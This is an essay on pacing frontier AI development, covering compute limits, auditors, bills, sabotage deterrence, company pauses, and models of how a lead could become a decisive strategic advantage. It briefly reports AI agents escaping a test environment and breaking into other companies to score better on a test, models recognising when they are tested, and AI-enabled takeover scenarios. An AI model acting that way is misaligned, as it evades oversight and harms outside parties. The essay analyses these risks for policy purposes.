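Better software also makes chips a weaker basis for control. If the computing needed to train a given model falls by two thirds every year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and some took far less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26 as its threshold.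 A treaty with the same threshold could miss some of the best models in the world.

One alternative is to target the feedback loop directly by limiting how much computing a company may use for AI research, while leaving it free to serve customers. But inspectors would have to tell research from ordinary use, which is difficult when the researchers are copies of the model that customers use.

### Auditors and regulators

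Counting chips doesn't reveal whether a model is dangerous or whether a company is keeping its promises, so somebody has to look inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Banks have a similar arrangement with the supervisors who work in their offices. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable.

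METR's study of Anthropic showed how hard that line is to draw. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the heavy redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they apply to nearly everything an outsider would need to check how fast a company is moving. A partial remedy would be to show the details to an inspector who may publish only a verdict, although rivals would then have to trust the inspector.

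OpenAI made the same commitment soon after Anthropic. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has quite delivered employee-like access, because protecting trade secrets turned out to be expensive and annoying. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to follow only the letter of the rules.

An auditor can find a breach, but usually only a government can impose a serious penalty for it. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a regulator modelled on the one for American aviation. Outside experts would test whether the largest models could help carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that made these dangers worse. The government could block a model that failed.

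How useful that power is depends on when the government may use it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post on techtrenches.dev, describes a draft bill that leaked in October and that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A company could start a runaway long before anyone could prove a danger that specific.

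A national regulator can make all the companies on its territory slow down at once, which they may be unable to arrange themselves. Competitors who agree to limit their progress risk breaking antitrust law, so Amodei's plan for coordination among companies in democratic countries needs the American government to grant an exemption. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down, with little setup time. The government has no such authority over companies in China.

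### The threat of sabotage

States could also try to deter each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence ahead of the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.

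They argued that something like this already exists, because large training projects are easy to find and a single determined rival could disrupt one. They wanted governments to make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on which projects count as destabilising, allowing AI-assisted inspections, and making clear how they would escalate. Controls on chips and on stolen models would keep the number of states involved small.

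Mowshowitz replies that such a threat works only if everyone believes it. A state has to expect that some rival takes superintelligence seriously, will notice the attempt, will dare to attack, and will either succeed or start a total war. He points out that North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is also much less clearly defined than a bomb, so a government that didn't want a confrontation could tell itself that its rival wasn't attempting to build it.

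Each of these doubts lowers the chance that a rival will stop the project. If a rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing, a 50 per cent chance of attacking once it has noticed, and a 70 per cent chance of succeeding if it attacks, the project has only a 28 per cent chance of being stopped. By the formula for cheating, the penalty would then have to be about 2.6 times the gain to deter it. Mowshowitz doubts that limited sabotage would delay progress by even a few months, because developers keep backups and will defend themselves better as AI takes over more of the checking. Rivals could attack repeatedly, but each attack would raise the risk of war.

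Sabotage might also be dangerous when it worked. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival's secret cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. Mowshowitz still thinks governments should develop the option in case they need it. That seems right, but as a fallback for a treaty rather than a replacement. Threatening sabotage requires the same inspections and shared definition of what is forbidden as a treaty would, and it adds a risk of war.

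### The petition and the first pauses

Until the summer of 2026, support for a coordinated slowdown came mainly from outside the leading AI companies. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face and at least one other company in an attempt to score better on a test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow development. The employees wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure".

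The petition asked for the means to slow down but did not ask anyone to use them yet. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories included Amodei, other Anthropic leaders, and OpenAI's head of safety, and Anthropic endorsed the petition as a company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. None of this was binding, but people at rival companies now knew that many of their counterparts would also prefer to slow down together, which is useful to know in a stag hunt.

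OpenAI then held back some of its own work without waiting for an agreement. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, a problem that an agreement with inspections would solve.

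Between those two pauses, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in a September essay. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown. The administration preferred voluntary commitments, and on 29 September Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

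Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The accord does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI, but if the auditors get good access, they could help detect violations of a later agreement that does.

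### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

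Outsiders can't confirm much of this. The techtrenches post points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and will know when the run begins. The company had also disclosed in its October share prospectus a delay of more than a month, which it described as a risk to investors. The post treats this as evidence of marketing, but the disclosure also makes the delay more credible, because a false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences.

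Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group runs its mathematical model of AI progress with and without a policy and compares when AI reaches various milestones. The inputs are uncertain, so the model produces a wide range of delays. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect in this case.

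Delaying the pretraining run by six weeks sets Anthropic back only a few days, mainly because its research continues. The staff and their AI models can keep finding better methods, and the chips set aside for pretraining can presumably run experiments in the meantime. When the run starts, it will use better software than it would have had in November.

Acting alone can sometimes achieve more than this. The same group estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for research would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if developers kept it up throughout the transition. The wait achieves more than the longer delay in pretraining because it restricts the feedback loop and applies again to every new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,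 supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a runaway from a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which Häggström considers absurdly little, and the real delay would be shorter because the previous model could keep doing research during each wait.

Even if one company stopped completely, that would gain little more time than its lead over its rivals. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart and that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind American ones.

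A rule for the whole American industry could last longer. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. He generously assumes that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. He therefore wants to pause AI research immediately, try to negotiate a deal with China, and resume research slowly if that fails.

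#### Two readings of the pauses

Companies under intense pressure evidently still have some choice about slowing down, contrary to the strongest version of the inevitability claim, which implies that a leading company can't hold back when doing so would hurt it. OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days, and Anthropic delayed its next one. Both also kept finished models from the public for a time, and in October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by doing so.

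A defender of Vinge can reply that the pauses were short, partial and almost entirely voluntary. None lasted longer than the lead of the company that paused, and METR found that Anthropic sped up during the months when Amodei was calling for a slowdown. The model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts about this much caution from a team with a narrow lead. It also isn't obvious that pausing cost the companies money. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day it announced the delay, although some funds had to buy them that day because an index provider was adding the company.

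The second reading better explains the length of the pauses. A joint slowdown could last longer, because a company's lead limits how long it can pause only while its rivals keep moving.

### A limit on how well a model predicts text

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise these limits as safeguards improved. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

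They suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended for comparing companies. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 gives a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens.

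Loss has advantages as the basis for a limit. It is a single number, it improves fairly smoothly, and developers can often forecast it before a large run, so a limit could stop a model before anyone has trained it. Pachocki also reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had suddenly begun producing groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft soon published a figure of 0.819 for its own model, and that the two figures were comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and its way of dividing text into tokens.

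Without a shared method, rivals can get different scores for equally good models. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 200 on a passage of text. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the length of the text rather than the number of tokens removes this difference, but the rivals would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of their training data.

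Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures four days later. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and his main objection was that loss measures only pretraining. A company can make a model far more capable through reinforcement learning without changing its loss. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic uses internally:

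| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also warned that companies could cheat. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong, with almost no drawback. A limit on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers the riskier stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Its larger models have scored slightly better on automated tests for misbehaviour, although Kaplan cautions that they are also better at recognising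 when they are being tested.

These are good objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed using it with other measurements. Kaplan would add tests of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but they give negotiators more to argue about. Some, such as AI's effect on a company's research, are hard to estimate even for a team with weeks of inside access. OpenAI has not proposed a figure, a date, or anyone to enforce the limits.

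### What governments have proposed

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also called for an international agreement. His office announced that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, but also many members whose consent matters much less, and the announcement doesn't commit anyone to a particular limit.

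Bills proposed in the US Congress would have legal force if passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence outright.

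A rule about releases does little to stop a runaway, because a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act addresses this problem more directly, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If it became law in January 2027, they would begin in about July 2028, after the AI Futures Project expects AI to have taken over research. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but to enact the bill they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

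| Measure | What it limits | Who could check | Cost of a breach | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | Some training, for up to two weeks at a time | OpenAI | None | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Nothing about pace | Outside auditors, from the end of December | None in law | Six American companies |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research use of new models | Anthropic, and perhaps its evaluators | Damage to its reputation | Anthropic |
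| OpenAI's proposed limits | Loss and other measures, with no figures yet | Nobody named | None named | Companies that volunteer |
| Manchester Compact | No stated limit | Independent checkers, not yet chosen | None announced | States that sign |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release without approval | A federal regulator | The government blocks the model | Companies under American law |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Possibly the growth of capabilities | Evaluators inside companies | Blocked models and legal liability | Companies under American law |

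Every measure already in force relies on a company's good faith, and the only measures with serious penalties are proposals. None of them sets a capability limit that an inspector could apply today. The auditors due by the end of December are the most useful practical step so far because they could make later limits enforceable.

### What China says and who would gain

American officials often cite China as the reason not to slow down. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The AI Futures Project's essay on delaying superintelligence to 2040 proposes that the United States and China negotiate a joint pause in frontier research, open AI companies to more scrutiny and spread power across more companies and countries. Semafor's *View* compares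 the plan to a fairy tale because it would need world leaders to set aside politics and greed.

China's public position is more mixed than Bessent suggested. The state-run newspaper Global Times attacked Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, preserve American dominance and exclude China from global governance. But according to Semafor, China's top diplomat has said the country is speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation. In November, the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. These statements don't commit China to a slowdown, but they suggest that it objects partly to who sets the terms. Under Amodei's plan, democracies would coordinate first and negotiate with China afterwards.

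Smaller companies make a similar complaint about Anthropic and OpenAI. If testing and auditing cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $500 million would pay 10 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The rules Amodei now proposes would apply only at or near the frontier, so they would spare most small companies but not a new one about to catch up.

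The kind of limit in an agreement determines whether it protects the leaders. A fixed ceiling on capability helps followers, because the leader has to stop there while they catch up. A speed limit helps the leader by lengthening its lead. If everyone's progress slows by half, the gap in capability stays the same, but the follower needs twice as long to reach the leader's current level, so a one-year lead becomes a two-year lead. China would therefore have reason to prefer a ceiling and the United States a speed limit.

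Amodei has compared a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles, and said such a limit is just at the edge of what is possible. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep more missile launchers than the United States, which accepted this partly because it was ahead in other weapons. Negotiators on AI could look for a similar trade, such as a ceiling that lets China catch up in return for inspections of its data centres. Verifying such a deal would be harder than counting missile silos by satellite.

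## How large a lead becomes and how long it lasts

If no agreement holds, some developer will be ahead when AI takes over AI research. That developer might be able to dominate the rest, or it might just earn more for a year or two. The outcome depends on how fast the leader improves and how fast everyone else catches up.

In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's essay, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if technology builds on itself faster than knowledge spreads, the differences between groups will grow, perhaps until one small group is dominant. In *Re: Singularity or Holocaust?*, a mailing-list post from that February, Sandberg (1998) tried to settle the matter with equations and doubted that the spread of knowledge would be enough to stop these differences from growing.

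In his model, each group's technology Y grows at a rate *a* through its own efforts, and each group also gains from what all the groups know. If sharing costs nothing, then for any group n

growth in Yₙ = aYₙ + s × (sum of every group's Y)

where s measures how much they share. Subtract one group's equation from another's and the shared term disappears, so the difference between them grows at the rate *a* however much they share. Sandberg concluded that the leaders could close the gap only by slowing themselves down.

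He was right about the absolute difference, but the ratio can shrink even as the difference grows. Suppose *a* is 0.5, *s* is 0.1, and two groups start at 2 and 1. After ten years they are at about 1,719 and 1,571. The difference has grown 148-fold, but the leader, once twice as advanced as the other group, is now only 9 per cent ahead. The ratio matters more for most kinds of rivalry; a navy with 110 ships facing 100, for example, is in a weaker position than one with two ships facing one.

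In a reply with the same title, Hanson (1998) recommended using standard models of economic growth instead of made-up equations. This was good advice because the answer depends heavily on how a model represents copying.

### Growth against copying

A simpler formula, similar to ones economists use for poor countries catching up with rich ones, follows the ratio directly. Let G be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. Let g be the leader's growth rate, and let k be the rate at which a follower who only copies closes the difference. Then

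dG/dt = g − kG

The leader's progress widens the gap G at a steady rate g. Copying narrows it at a rate kG, which is faster when the gap is large because there is more to copy. The two effects balance when G = g/k, so the ratio settles at e^(g/k). The leader takes 1/k years to advance by g/k, so the lag is 1/k years whatever the value of g.

| k | Lag | Gap if capability doubles yearly | Gap if capability grows tenfold yearly |
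|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 years | 16-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 4-fold | 100-fold |
| 1 | 1 year | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 4 | 3 months | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold |

A lag of a few years can therefore mean either near equality or domination. Knowing only that China is a year behind, or that households are two years behind, isn't enough to tell which.

The gap adjusts gradually when the pace of growth changes. With k at 0.5, if yearly growth suddenly went from doubling to tenfold, the gap would rise from 4-fold to 20-fold in about 1.4 years and approach 100-fold over the next several years. If progress then stopped at a technological ceiling, a possibility Sandberg considered, the gap would fall from about 100-fold to 10-fold after 1.4 years and about 3-fold after 2.8, so a leader would have limited time to use its advantage.

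Most of the disagreement about leads is about whether k rises with g. If AI speeds up both copying and research tenfold, the two-year lag shrinks to ten weeks and the ratio stays the same. AI can help a follower read papers and work out how a rival's product functions, but it is less clear that AI can speed up hiring a rival's staff, recruiting a spy or building a chip factory by the same factor.

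Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), observes that secrets have half-lives, because people leak and steal them. A secret with a half-life of one year has a 71 per cent chance of surviving six months. If research runs at ten times its usual pace while leaks stay as frequent, those six months contain five years' worth of progress at the usual pace, and the owner still has a 71 per cent chance of keeping the secret throughout.

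Sandberg also saw a limit on how far ahead a small group could get. A complex project needs specialists from many fields, so a group has to grow or trade with outsiders to lead in all of them. AI that can do the specialists' work would largely remove that limit.

In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge expected new technology to be so superior and so easy to install that people everywhere would have to adopt it, even where they had invested heavily in older technology. He thought geography would matter less, and that poverty might be scattered through the world "city block by city block". Frontier AI has not spread that easily so far; a country can download a published model in an afternoon, but China still can't get enough advanced chips.

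### What would make a lead decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), part of a reading guide to the book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Whoever held such an advantage might use it to create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making body able to solve all the world's major coordination problems.

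Bostrom's main argument is that a small lag becomes a large gap when progress accelerates. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes a year and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is 1.2 times as capable as a follower three months behind on the same path. If the follower stays three months behind, the leader is 11 times as capable by its tenth doubling.

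Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's guide, thought this was unlikely to put one small group in charge. A small group with a new technology usually sells it, because it is worth more when more people use it, and the rest of the world then does most of the further research. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need about a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else.

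His estimate needs updating because AI companies have grown so much. If the projection Heffernan cites is right, the five largest American spenders will invest about $150 billion each in 2026. A company of that size would need about a 65-fold rise to match what Christiano's team could do with a 10,000-fold rise. That is still enormous, but less implausible for a company in the middle of a runaway.

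One reader of the guide objected that a project wouldn't have to outproduce the whole world, because controlling the most important armies might be enough. Christiano replied that armies would be more likely to seize the company's assets than the company would be to take control of the armies. His reply is convincing for a company whose data centres are in a strong state, but it hardly applies to a state that has the lead itself.

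Another reader offered the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others pointed out that European diseases and large numbers of local allies were major reasons the Spanish won, so the case is poor evidence that technology alone can be decisive. But it suggests that a leader may not need superiority over everyone at once if it can persuade some of its rivals' enemies to fight on its side.

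Grace adds that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because copies of the same model might work for thousands of different owners. Both the quality of a company's best model and the company's share of the world's AI therefore matter.

How long a lead has to be to matter also depends on the kind of competition. An advantage of one millisecond would go unnoticed in most industries, but in high-speed share trading it is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to estimates that Sandberg (2018) cites.

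### How long earlier leads lasted

Bostrom looked at past technology races and, in Grace's summary, found that the leading projects were usually a few months to a few years ahead. The best-known contests of the Cold War fit that range:

| Technology | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
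| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

These leads were short partly because the country in second place was rich, alarmed and already working on the same thing. China, by contrast, did not put a person into orbit until 2003. The table is therefore a reasonable guide to a race between the United States and China, but not to how far behind most other countries would be.

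A long lead in AI might come from a single breakthrough or from years of faster progress. Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher before becoming an economist, doubted that single discoveries matter so much. In a passage Grace quotes, he says he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more. The transformer is probably the best counterexample, but Google published it and so gained no lasting lead.

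Sandberg (1998), in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, also doubted that one breakthrough could let its inventor leave everyone else behind, since nothing like that had ever happened. He thought the most dangerous situation would be one where a group could secretly plan a jump ahead. If there were many groups at every level of capability, the weaker ones could ally against the strongest, provided they saw it pulling away. He therefore wanted the leading groups to demand openness from one another.

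### Whether a gradual take-off is enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, argued that a lead could become decisive even without an overnight takeoff. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and gave at least a 30 per cent chance that a single project would still become able to take over the world.

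He borrowed the Elo rating from chess, in which a 400-point advantage means about a 90 per cent chance of winning. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. As an example, he imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a three-year lead would be decisive if progress were ten times faster, and a lead of about four months would be decisive if it were 100 times faster.

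The comparison is more convincing for aircraft than for ships. Kokotajlo points out that iron-hulled steamships made the fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. But France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in November 1859, and Britain launched a stronger one 13 months later. New weapons can make old ones worthless without giving anyone a lasting advantage, because rivals can build the new ones too.

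He also makes an arithmetic mistake. In his scenario, the leading project is six months ahead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, and at 100 times it equals 50. Five years is a serious advantage, but well short of the 30 his argument requires. Six months would equal 30 years only if progress were 60 times as fast as usual.

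#### What lengthens or shortens a lead

Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries. A company that does this can use its own discoveries along with everything its rivals publish, so it can stay ahead even if the rest of the world discovers more in total. It loses sales by hoarding, but he noted that the AI company DeepMind had gone years without a profit and lost its parent roughly a billion dollars a year.

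Companies now avoid much of that cost by selling a model's answers over the internet while keeping its weights and training methods secret. The revenue helps pay for more chips, although a rival can train its own model on the answers.

Spies, hackers, leaks and departing staff all shorten a lead. Kokotajlo thought they would become only a little more effective while research became 10 to 100 times as fast. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Bostrom expected that even a company watching a rival closely would need months to change its approach. A reader of Grace's guide asked why the company couldn't just run the rival's code. It could if it had stolen a finished model and owned suitable chips, but if it had stolen only the training code, it would still have to pay for the training.

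Some advantages are self-reinforcing. A company known to be ahead attracts researchers and investors more easily, and having more users gives it more data. It can also lobby for rules that newcomers struggle to meet.

Rivals might form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo answered that a successful coalition would just be another project with a decisive advantage. That stretches the term "decisive advantage", because a coalition that included most of the world's governments would be closer to the joint control many people want than to the takeover they fear.

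#### The mistake he found

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew the central argument, explaining that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rivals find 30 a year, it is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, its lead shrinks to less than four months, and it would need 900 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

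He compares two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As both accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90 per cent of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that blows on both cars equally, the time between them shrinks greatly. The wind stands for published research.

The formula for the gap can include this wind. If only a share h of the leader's progress is private, the ratio settles at e^(hg/k). With tenfold yearly growth and k at 0.5:

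| Private share of the leader's progress | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100-fold | 2 years |
| 30% | 4-fold | 7 months |
| 10% | 1.6-fold | 10 weeks |

In the review, Kokotajlo still guesses that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A 4-fold gap looks too small for that, but if k were 0.1, the same 30 per cent would produce a 1,000-fold gap. The size of the gap is extremely sensitive to how well the leader keeps its secrets, which is hard for an outsider to estimate.

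He also reports that Christiano accepted that a major state could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and doubted only that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he had imagined a company using AI to help it gain control of the American government through lobbying and activism, and had never imagined it fighting that government. This would answer the objection that the state could seize the company, provided the company gained control before the state acted.

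### The American nuclear monopoly

For a little over four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. This is the closest historical case to a decisive strategic advantage, and people still disagree about whether it was one. Sandberg listed four things that a technology and its owner would need for dominance:

| Condition | The United States from 1945 to 1949 |
|---|---|
| Nothing can stop the technology, including simple measures such as hiding | Propeller bombers had to get past Soviet fighters, and the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe in reply |
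| The owner is far enough ahead to prevent rivals from developing it | Short of war, Washington had no way to stop the Soviet programme, which had stolen much of the design |
| The owner can detect rivals' attempts | American aircraft detected the first Soviet test only after it happened, years before the date intelligence analysts thought most likely |
| The owner is willing to use it for dominance, even if desperate rivals hit back | President Truman never tried |

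Sandberg concluded that nuclear weapons weren't a dominant technology. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Scott Alexander's blog, reaches the opposite conclusion about the same years. It presents the choice as one between striking and winning automatically, and giving up the advantage and having the Cold War. It adds that John von Neumann wanted to strike in 1947. On this reading, the first three conditions held well enough, and only the will to strike was missing.

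The American stockpile was too small to guarantee victory over the Soviet Union in 1947. The United States had about 13 bombs in the middle of that year and about 50 a year later, each roughly as powerful as those dropped on Japan. A reader of Grace's guide observed that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. The American advantage was greatest just before it ended, when the factories had produced bombs in large numbers.

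Forethought's thought experiment imagines a century of progress in a decade. At that pace, about 200 days would have separated the discovery of fission from the first nuclear test, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons would have lasted about five months. If everything else had sped up equally, the shorter lead would have made no difference. But if only research had sped up, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in December 1945, when the United States had perhaps two.

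Faster research can make a lead in physical weapons less useful, because a rival catches up before the leader's factories have produced much. But a company can run a newly trained AI model on all its chips the same day, so a short lead in AI could be worth more than a short lead in bombs. If the AI had to design a weapon, have someone test it and wait for a factory to build it, a rival could again catch up before the leader had produced many.

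A government with a lead in superintelligence might also be more willing to use it than Truman was to use his nuclear lead. Truman could have used his only by killing very large numbers of people. Alexander suggests on his blog that superintelligence might allow a bloodless change of regime. That might tempt a government that would never start a nuclear war.

### Nuclear deterrence and industrial growth

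A leader in AI would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence, unlike stealth or hypersonic missiles, will give whoever leads on it a decisive military advantage. That advantage would be decisive against China or the United States only if it removed the other side's ability to retaliate.

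Rendall and colleagues describe how analysts fear this could happen. AI might find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that the leader could destroy them, or it might run a missile defence that stops every missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues, in a chapter of the same 2025 collection as Kreps's essay, that countermeasures could thwart these attempts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

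Few leaders would attack a nuclear-armed rival even with AI's help, because the odds favour the defender. If AI had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of finding all ten, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. A missile defence with a 99 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would have about a 37 per cent chance of stopping all 100.

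Both calculations assume that the odds for each submarine or warhead are independent, which may be wrong. A new sensor that found one submarine might find them all. The leader might also attack the communications a government uses to order a launch, which would make the number of submarines matter less. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's confidence as well as Fearon's. Advanced AI might also make nuclear forces easier to hide.

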